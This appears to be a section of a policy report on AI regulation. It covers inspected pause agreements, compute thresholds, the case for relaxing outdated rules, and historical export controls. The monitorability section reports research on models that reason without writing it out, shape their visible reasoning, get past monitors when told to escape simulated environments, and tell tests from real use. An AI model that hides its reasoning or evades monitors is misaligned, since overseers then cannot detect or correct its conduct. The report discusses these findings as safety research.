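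Such a clause also needs a trigger that companies can't easily dispute. The size of the American lead would be a poor trigger because estimates differ widely. A Chinese law is easier to observe, but Beijing could pass one and not enforce it. Complying with disclosure rules takes too little time to need such a clause. The clause is most useful for pacing rules, and each government would want proof that the other was complying with them.

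### Agreements that each side can check

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on such proof in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases, and by 1991 the two had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

Gan models a similar agreement on AI as a game to study how long it could last. Two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop improving their models for up to 36 months while continuing their safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly resumes development and the other doesn't react in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0.

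With inspections, a country that catches the other cheating in time can restart, which reduces the cheater's payoff to 1.0. If *p* is the chance of this, cheating doesn't pay as long as

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that *p* must be at least 32 percent. Suppose that inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and that a country has *w* months to respond before the cheater overtakes it. Then *p* equals 1 − e^(−*mw*), and *m* has to be at least 0.383/*w*. But inspections cost each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

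If the follower started a secret project at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips, so a project that started later would move faster, taking 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the time needed to catch up falls below 6.9 months, and the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than cooperation is worth.

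| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

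Gan chose the payoffs, and no evidence supports these particular numbers. The standard of deterrence is also low, since at the minimum level of inspection a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent, inspectors would have to detect cheating at more than three times the highest rate that either country would pay for. And if the danger from AI is as great as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the cheater go ahead, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

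The dates are therefore much less reliable than the explanations of what changes them. Making inspection cheaper helps most, which supports the Institute for Progress's proposals to fund verification research and build a data center whose activity outsiders can fully check.

Inspecting AI would be harder than counting missiles. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system that would ban training runs above a compute limit, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Only a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, which would help inspectors. But a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of somewhere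 between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need a tenth as many in about two years at the slow end, or in about seven months at the fast end. Inspectors would soon have to watch much smaller data centers.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt superintelligence development, but governments that want only to slow or steer AI would need most of the same monitoring. The table also suggests they shouldn't wait too long to reach an agreement. An agreement is easier to keep while one side is clearly behind in computing power, so chip controls could make it last longer, as long as they don't lead Beijing to refuse inspectors.

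## The argument from fast technical change

The technical progress that would force inspectors to watch ever smaller data centers also makes ordinary safety rules outdated. People who want to relax those rules draw on two older ideas. One is the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. (Pacing rules, which aim to slow AI down, are unrelated.) In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) think the problem is worse for AI because a model may have abilities unknown even to its developer. As a warning, they cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress regulated home taping shortly before personal computers gave people another way to copy music.

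The other idea is a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unpaved roads. The dilemma is as much a reason not to wait as a reason not to make rules early. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct.

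Neither idea is enough to justify relaxing a particular rule. For that, four more things have to be true:

- AI changes faster than officials can revise the rule.
- The change makes the rule useless or harmful, and not just less accurate.
- Nobody could write a version that lasts longer or is easier to update.
- Developers will control the danger without the rule, or the government will still have time to act later.

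Whether officials can keep up depends on who has the power to change the rule. Congress is slow, but New York amended its RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it, and the federal government used its existing export powers against Anthropic's Mythos about two months after the model's limited release. The argument is most often vague about what makes a rule obsolete, since people call rules "obsolete" for several different reasons.

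### Four meanings of "obsolete"

Suppose a country requires every drone over 2 kilograms to carry a radio beacon, so that airports can detect it and stop flights. New technology could make this rule outdated in four ways.

| What has changed | In the example | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule picks out the wrong target | New drones weigh 500 grams and can still wreck a jet engine | Lower the weight limit or replace it |
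| The required measure no longer works | Pilots can switch off the beacon with a phone app | Require another way to detect drones |
| The danger has gone | Every airliner has engines that drones can't damage | Repeal the rule |
| The cost has come to exceed the benefit | The beacons jam ambulance radios, which costs more lives than the rule saves | Repeal the rule, unless a cheaper one would work |

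In all four cases, a drone company could truthfully complain that the law is out of date. But if the reason is that drones have become lighter, repealing the law would free the heavy drones from regulation and leave the light ones unregulated, as they are now. If the reason is the phone app, repeal would end the warnings that airports still get from pilots who leave their beacons on.

It isn't always clear whether a change revises a rule or removes it. If nobody can find another way to detect drones, the beacons may do too little good to justify their cost. The country could then stop requiring them, but it would need some other protection, such as a ban on flying drones near airports, because a drone could still bring down an airliner.

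### Why compute thresholds lose accuracy

The most common example of an outdated AI rule is the training-compute threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it has become a weaker one.

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Even at Barnett's slowest rate, they need only about a tenth as much after two years. Developers can also make a large model out of a smaller one they have already trained, which is called model expansion. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos assume that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute, and they propose halving the threshold for models made this way. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward its total, but fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to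 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so counting it rarely changes which models the law covers.

The other reason is that more of the computing now happens after training. A finished model can often give a better answer if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. This computing is called inference, and it doesn't count toward either threshold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for its effect, with both kinds of compute measured in powers of ten:

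effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and given 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference should perform about as well as a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the California threshold (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). The 0.7 is a rough middle value. The studies that Ord cites support values from 0.5 to 1, which would put the result between 10^26 and 10^28.

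Ord adds that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference, although OpenAI had already shown a model making use of 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. This limit does little to protect against cyberattacks, because a computer can also check whether an attacker's program has broken into a system. The expense is a better safeguard, since whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra computing each time.

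A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 put three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above 10^25. None of the three came from Anthropic or Google, perhaps because developers seldom publish their operation counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, enough to strain the agencies that supervise them.

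The threshold can be too high or too low because people want it to serve two purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day has to rise as developers train larger ones, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to fall as such models become cheaper to train. American export controls on computers ran into similar trouble with numerical limits decades earlier.

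Gov. Gavin Newsom made the second complaint when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews both critics and defenders and concludes that thresholds are still useful for picking out models that need a closer look. The critics' complaint that the rules aim at the wrong target is a reason to revise them. Repealing SB 53 because it misses dangerous small models would leave the large ones uncovered too.

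### What could replace them

Legislators could count inference along with training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum much like Ord's, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track unusually heavy use of a model. But the same model would then fall under the rule for some customers and not others, and cloud companies would have to learn what their customers were doing. Ord suggests the simpler repair of keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models specially trained to use extra inference.

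A capability test measures danger more directly than compute does. A rule could apply, for example, to any model that can break into a simulated company network without help. But a model can't be tested until it exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Tests also become outdated, and models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. Regulators can't test every model, so they would still need a measure like compute to decide which to test first.

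OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommends in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by another yardstick, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity falls as a model improves, whether the improvement comes from more computing or a better method, so it would still work as algorithms improved. But it doesn't measure the gains from reasoning at length, a weakness that Pachocki admits, according to Mint's *Explained*.

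Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit would have treated them as nearly the same model. Companies also divide text into pieces of different sizes. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more pieces per word, which would make its models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Measuring the error per character would remove most of this distortion, but companies would still have to agree on the test text.

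Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the rules should apply to companies, with frontier developers identified by features such as their spending on AI research. The federal FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending in this way. A company that spends billions can't escape such a rule by finding a cleverer way to train its model, and the rule can cover models that the company uses only internally. Under the EU's AI Act, which regulates models, companies often can't tell whether changing an existing model creates a new one with its own legal duties. Regulating companies avoids this problem, but a small company with a dangerous model would escape the rule. A legislature could close that gap by letting regulators add a smaller company whose model fails a capability test.

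Regulators could also pay more attention to how people use models after release. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that the basic technology for 15 is already in commercial operation. None of them would be adequate against a capable government that ran the model itself. Recent evidence suggests that one of the 20, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable.

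### A safeguard that weakens while the danger remains

Developers often use a second model to monitor an AI agent for misconduct during a long task. The monitor can see the agent's actions and read its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. For instance, the agent may write that it plans to get around a restriction before it does so.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on December 2, reports on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It finds that many of the properties that make an agent possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked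 to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated environments, the models also got past a monitor more often if it could see only their actions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying how training affects models. As models get better at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Training by trial and reward, or on text that other models wrote, can give them more control over the reasoning they do write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but it expects more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

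Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2025 that required developers to monitor their agents' written reasoning. A developer could now fairly call the law outdated because such monitoring no longer works as well, but the danger would remain. AISI told the British government that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so repealing the law would remove a weakened safeguard without an equally good substitute.

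In this case, fast technical change is an argument for a stricter rule. Congress could revise the law to require additional monitoring, or to restrict what agents may do when their developers can't monitor them well. Pachocki goes further and wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them will pass until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as finding a replacement for monitors that read a model's reasoning.

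### Speed also counts against freezing the law

A law that stops states from regulating AI for several years can itself become outdated as the technology changes. Legislators who write such a law have to guess which dangers will appear before it expires, just as they do when they write a safety rule. At a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticized a federal proposal to block state rules for three years because it would keep states from responding to new risks in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

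According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. If the length kept doubling every eight months, tasks would be about 23 times as long after three years. If it doubled every five months, they would be almost 150 times as long. Nobody knows whether either trend will last, so it is risky to fix the law that far ahead. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have required predicting AI's progress over an even longer period.

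Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, replied on the same panel that the real question is whether the country has a harmonized national approach. That is a reasonable goal, and a federal law that an agency could update might respond to new dangers faster than 50 legislatures. A federal ban on state rules that puts nothing in their place is harder to defend. Winter and Bullock think Congress would be unlikely to reverse such a ban or to follow it soon with a substantial AI law, since only 27 bills became law in 2023. They accept that federal law will eventually have to override some state rules, but they want Congress to decide on its own approach first, as they say it has always done with earlier technologies.

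### Rules that are easier to update

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency decide. They point to SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. CSIS thinks the full cost was much higher, so the example may be less dramatic. Still, if SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed another bill to lower the limit.

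The main objection is that agencies gain power over an important industry without facing voters. The Supreme Court has also limited how much of this power Congress can hand over. Another risk is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Frontier AI seems especially prone to capture because a few developers have most of the expertise and can hire an agency's best staff. An agency could also weaken a rule quietly by raising its threshold, whereas legislators would have to vote in public to repeal it. The law can reduce these risks by limiting how far an agency may move a threshold and requiring it to publish its evidence.

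Frequent changes to thresholds also create uncertainty, because developers plan training runs months in advance. An agency could apply a new threshold only to runs that start after a notice period, but it would then react more slowly to a sudden danger.

Legislators can also give a rule an expiry date, which forces them to look at it again. But a useful rule can lapse because they are busy or divided. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal program that protected chemical plants against terrorists. One senator blocked a quick vote, and the program expired, although nobody had shown that the danger was gone. Expiry dates are better suited to bans on state regulation, because if Congress fails to act, the states get their powers back. For safety rules, a compulsory review avoids an accidental lapse, but legislators can ignore its findings.

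A law can also last longer if it requires a result and leaves the method to the developer. For example, it might require developers to keep outsiders from stealing their model weights without specifying the security software. SB 53 is flexible in a related way because developers write their own safety frameworks. If monitoring a model's written reasoning stops working, a developer can switch to another safeguard without waiting for a new law.

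A broad duty lets a developer choose a weak method, and regulators may not find out until something goes wrong. It also leaves an honest company unsure whether it has done enough. Independent audits would help with both problems, but Schruers says lawmakers would first have to define what the auditors should measure. His point is fair, and it would also apply to the audits developers promised under the White House Accord.

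### Building the ability to regulate first

Winter and Bullock call their broader answer to Collingridge's dilemma "radical optionality". They argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on building the capacity to regulate well later. They reason that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that some government oversight will eventually be necessary, and that agencies need years to prepare for it.

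Winter and Bullock would start by requiring developers to disclose information and by protecting whistleblowers, then add outside audits. They would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money, and help agencies compete for technical staff. Britain's AISI gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, and they think even that is far too little. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months.

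This strategy addresses both halves of the dilemma because officials would learn about the dangers earlier and be better able to act on them later. Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules at this stage, but their argument doesn't support relaxing the existing light ones. They consider SB 53 and the RAISE Act acceptable substitutes until Congress passes national disclosure rules, because repealing the two laws would leave officials with less information.

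One objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock want elected officials to supervise it closely and deliberately leave out broad emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that a government can turn such powers against a company it wants to punish.

That caution leaves a gap in the plan. If CAISI found that a new model was too dangerous to release, it would have no power of its own to stop the release. The government would need an existing law that happened to fit, or a new one from Congress. Winter and Bullock mention a possible solution, which is for legislators to pass rules in advance that take effect only when a specific event occurs. For example, Congress could require government approval for releases once a test showed that models could carry out a major cyberattack alone. Everyone would have to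 trust the test, which will be harder if models can tell they are being tested.

The plan, which Winter and Bullock published in April 2026, also assumes that governments have time to prepare. By the end of November, AISI was warning that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it stressed the high uncertainty. If AISI is right, governments may have to adopt some rules before their agencies are fully ready to enforce them.

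## Past cases in which rivals or technology had made a rule useless

Governments have sometimes kept a rule long after foreign suppliers or new technology made it useless, and people who want to relax AI rules can fairly cite those mistakes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, fast computers and communications satellites, and companies complained that foreigners could get the same things elsewhere. In earlier decades, a new way of carrying telephone calls had undermined a legal monopoly at home. Companies' complaints were at least partly right in all four cases, though the evidence was often weaker than they suggested.

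### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys make encryption stronger, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. During the Cold War the main users were armies and governments, so the State Department treated encryption products as munitions and required a license to export them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of outside experts, says the controls served two purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption, because strong encryption would hamper American eavesdropping abroad, and they let the government see what companies were developing.

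From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit encryption keys, but those keys soon proved too weak. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A few months later a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 machine. Software companies argued that foreign customers would turn to rivals who could sell them something stronger. Critics of the export controls cited a running survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996.

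The National Research Council found some merit in both sides' arguments. The controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because few foreign companies built it into general-purpose software and most people don't bother with a separate encryption program. Its committee also read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found basic flaws, such as a British product that accepted one-character keys. But the committee had no reason to think that similar American products were safer on average, and it noted that major powers already had practically unbreakable encryption of their own.

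The controls also made Americans less secure. The Netscape browser sold in shops had strong encryption, but the version anyone could download had to use encryption weak enough to export. Most Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad.

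The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. Companies would be free to export products with 56-bit keys, which take about 65,000 times as long to break as 40-bit ones, and the limit would rise as technology improved. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. The Clinton administration was more cautious. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let companies export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to work on "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge.

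*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22 percent more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. An industry coalition that opposed US export controls on encryption helped pay for the survey, and a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. Better evidence comes from Brokat, a German company that had won half the European market for internet banking software after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

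The security agencies still objected. In July 1999 Congress was considering the SAFE Act, a bill to lift most of the controls. Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), testified that much of the world's communication was still unencrypted and that lifting the controls immediately would help adversaries encrypt more of it. McNamara (1999) also said in *Statement for the Record* that the agency would lose its chance to examine products before export. In *Testimony of Janet Reno*, the attorney general warned of risks to public safety.

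Two months later the administration announced that it would lift most of the controls itself. According to Chalmers, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that the defense and intelligence agencies strongly supported the plan and had written its first draft. The plan kept the review that McNamara had wanted to save, so it was only a partial reversal.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the plan into effect that January. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to foreign businesses and individuals. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but still needed a license to sell them anything more specialized. The embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

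Strong encryption soon became standard in browsers and online shops. Outsiders can't tell how much intelligence the NSA lost, because the evidence is secret. The old limits were still causing trouble in 2015. Programmers had left the weak export versions in their code, and researchers showed that year that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using them.

### Computer exports

Fast computers can help a country design nuclear weapons or break codes, so the United States required licenses to export computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers kept exceeding that limit. William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, said in 1993 that it would be "impractical to control" machines that were likely to be on sale in shops.

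| Date | Speed at which controls began (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 12,500 |
| Announced August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Announced January 2001 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

Johnson (2000) explained in testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO) that the 1996 policy divided countries into four groups. The figures from 2000 on apply to the third group, 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The limit for that group rose 95-fold in six years.

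GAO, Congress's auditor, criticized both the limits on computer exports and the way officials raised them. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines. A country could buy many slower computers without a license and link them into a cluster faster than anything it could import legally. In testimony, GAO (2001) called MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) an "outdated and invalid" measure and repeated its advice that the government convene experts to look for better safeguards.

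Yet the GAO didn't accept that easy availability alone justified each increase. Congress had required the president to explain any change in the limit, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the explanation for that year's increase didn't fully meet the requirements. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found a similar problem with the increase to 190,000, which the administration had justified mainly by the wide availability of such computers.

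Some of that availability was only a forecast. The administration had told Congress that powerful computers, mostly with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would become widely available in early 2002. The GAO thought that the administration had relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations, according to IT World Canada. Itanium sold far worse than Intel had predicted. A claim that a rival will soon have a technology therefore deserves more doubt than a claim that customers can already buy it.

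In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counted an operation on an ordinary processor as a third of one on the specialized vector processors in some supercomputers, which shifted the controls away from machines built from common parts. The first limit, 0.75 weighted teraflops, also became outdated, and the government had raised it to 70 by 2021. AI compute thresholds are losing accuracy for similar reasons.

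The government still wanted to control computing power after all these limits ended. Its current controls on AI chips again use numerical thresholds, but they have been easier to defend because so few companies can make the most advanced chips. A technology that is easy to get from foreign suppliers in one decade may be scarce in the next, so a government that drops a control because of foreign supply may later have good reason to restore it.

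### Communications satellites

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved the licensing of commercial satellite exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which is generally friendlier to exporters. Two years later *The New York Times* reported a criminal investigation into two American companies, Loral and Hughes. Investigators suspected them of giving China their findings on the failure of a Chinese rocket (Congressional Research Service, 2000). Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with missiles, so advice about rockets could also improve missiles. Congress ordered the satellites back onto the munitions list, and the change took effect on March 15, 1999 (Bureau of Export Administration, *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, 2000).

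Manufacturers said the State Department was too slow and understaffed. The Space Enterprise Council, an industry group within the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said they needed export licenses even to brief insurers and talk with their own foreign employees. It warned that delays would lead to lost contracts and a declining market share.

The American share declined, although estimates of where it started differ widely. The Space Review gives an average of 83 percent before the change and 50 percent afterward. CSIS gives 63 percent for 1996 to 1998, and industry figures from the time show a fall from 73 percent in 1998 to 52 percent by 2000.

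It is much harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Satellite exports fell by 40 percent between 1998 and 1999, according to Census Bureau figures. But a large satellite takes two or three years to build, so customers had probably ordered most of the 1999 deliveries before the rules changed. Worldwide manufacturing revenue also fell that year, from $11.8 billion to under $10 billion. Via Satellite (2000) conceded that it might be impossible to say exactly how much of the lost share was due to the controls. Lewis (2008), in *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology*, points to another cause. Governments in Europe, Japan, China and India wanted their own satellite industries and subsidized them, which they might have done whatever American law required.

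How customers and competitors behaved is better evidence against the controls than the market shares are. The Space Review reports that after 1999 Chinese operators stopped choosing satellites covered by American export rules and bought from Europe and elsewhere. China still got modern satellites, and American companies lost the sales. In a 2010 remark quoted by CSIS, Robert Gates, then defense secretary, complained that some European manufacturers advertised their satellites as free of American controls.

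Reform took so long partly because Congress had put the transfer into a statute, which no president could reverse alone. Congress restored the president's authority in a law signed in January 2013, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. This helped American companies sell satellites to other countries, but the government kept the ban on exporting them to China, which had prompted the controls.

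William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, called the U.S. industry's market share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). His prediction is hard to check because the market has changed so much. SpaceX, for example, now builds thousands of satellites for its own network rather than for sale.

### Long-distance telephone service

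The telephone case concerns economic regulation, specifically a rule on who could enter a market. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T carried nearly all long-distance calls in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw its prices and decided whether anyone else could build lines. Supporters of the monopoly argued mainly that a second cable network would waste money and that AT&T could use its long-distance profits to keep local service cheap.

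Microwave radio, which improved rapidly during the Second World War, weakened the first reason. A company could use it to relay calls between towers about 30 miles apart instead of laying cable across the land between them. In its 1959 *Above 890* decision, named after the radio frequencies involved, the FCC let businesses build microwave systems for their own use. AT&T responded by offering large customers steep discounts.

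In 1963 a small company called Microwave Communications, later MCI, asked to sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis. AT&T objected that newcomers would take the most profitable routes and leave it with the expensive ones. The FCC approved the application 4–3 in 1969 and invited similar companies into the market two years later. MCI then began selling ordinary long-distance calls, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favor in 1977. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case.

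AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to a little over half by the mid-1990s. Prices fell sharply too, partly because regulators moved some of the network's costs from long-distance calls to customers' monthly bills. Microwave towers had not removed the second reason for the monopoly, which was to pay for cheap local service, so the government had to find other ways to subsidize telephone service in rural areas and for poor households. Limits on the interest banks could pay depositors failed in a similar way once savers could move their money into funds that paid more.

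When the FCC opened the telephone equipment market to AT&T's competitors, it still protected the network from faulty equipment. AT&T had long stopped customers from connecting other companies' equipment, arguing that it might damage the network. The FCC ended that ban in 1968, but in the 1970s it set technical standards that all such equipment had to meet.

### Making companies prove that foreigners have it

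American export law has a formal way of judging the claim that a control is useless because foreigners can buy the product elsewhere. It is called the foreign availability test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 768.6 Criteria*, the bureau can recommend in a company's favor only if the evidence meets four conditions:

- The restricted country can actually get the product.
- The product comes from a source outside the United States.
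- There is enough of it to make the control ineffective.
- Its quality is comparable to that of the American product.

The company must first submit evidence, and the bureau starts a full assessment only once it has enough evidence to believe that foreign availability may exist (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013). Few companies seem to try. The bureau's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, a notice about the paperwork involved, listed two respondents, at 255 hours each.

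The government has also exempted products from the test when it expected to dislike the result. When President Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, the test would normally have applied, but he ordered that it not apply. He said that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts couldn't be discussed without revealing secrets. He may have been right about the secrets, but this left people outside the government unable to check.

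In 2020 the government made a similar test central to the licensing of private satellites that photograph the Earth. These satellites need a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) because sharp images can reveal troop movements and other military secrets. NOAA first proposed sorting satellites by the risk they posed. After companies objected, it decided to sort them by whether similar data was already on the market, according to Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA's Changes to its Remote Sensing Requirements* (2020).

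NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) describes three tiers of license conditions for satellites, based on who else offers the same data. A satellite is in Tier 1, which has the lightest conditions, if foreign companies or others outside the American licensing system already offer substantially the same data. It is in Tier 2 if only other American licensees offer such data, and in Tier 3, which has the strictest conditions, if nobody else does.

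Companies have a lighter burden of proof here than in export law, because the government has to examine the market before it sets conditions. Companies can submit examples of foreign data, and NOAA updates the limits of each tier at least quarterly, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization*. This also accounts for fast technical change, since the American conditions loosen as foreign satellites improve, without a new law or regulation.

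The Defense Department was especially worried about radar satellites, which can track targets on the ground. Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions on Remote Sensing Sats* (2020) reports that an earlier draft would have limited the sharpness of radar images and banned companies from sending radar data abroad. The final rule dropped most limits on sharpness but allowed extra conditions for Tier 3, many of which NOAA removed in August 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023).

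If Congress regulated AI in this way, the strictest rules would apply to models that no foreign developer could match. That would be awkward for people who say both that America must protect its lead and that rules are pointless because China has the same technology, since a larger lead weakens the second argument. In mid-2026, for example, the best American models could often exploit flaws in Chrome and China's Kimi K3 could not, so a company could not have met the condition of comparable quality for that ability.

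### Whether the same reasoning applies to safety rules

The three export controls were all meant to stop buyers from getting something. Once buyers could get it from someone else, the seller lost money and the danger stayed the same. The telephone monopoly had a different purpose, but it also depended on customers having few alternatives.

A rule that makes a company's own product safe is useful even if unsafe versions are available elsewhere. A law that requires good brakes prevents crashes by the cars it covers, even if another country sells cars with bad brakes. Likewise, if an American AI agent might disable its safeguards and damage a hospital's computers, testing and fixing it prevents the accidents it would have caused, even if a foreign agent has the same fault. Most disclosure rules also remain useful when foreign models are available, because only the developer can tell the government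 what its unreleased models can do.

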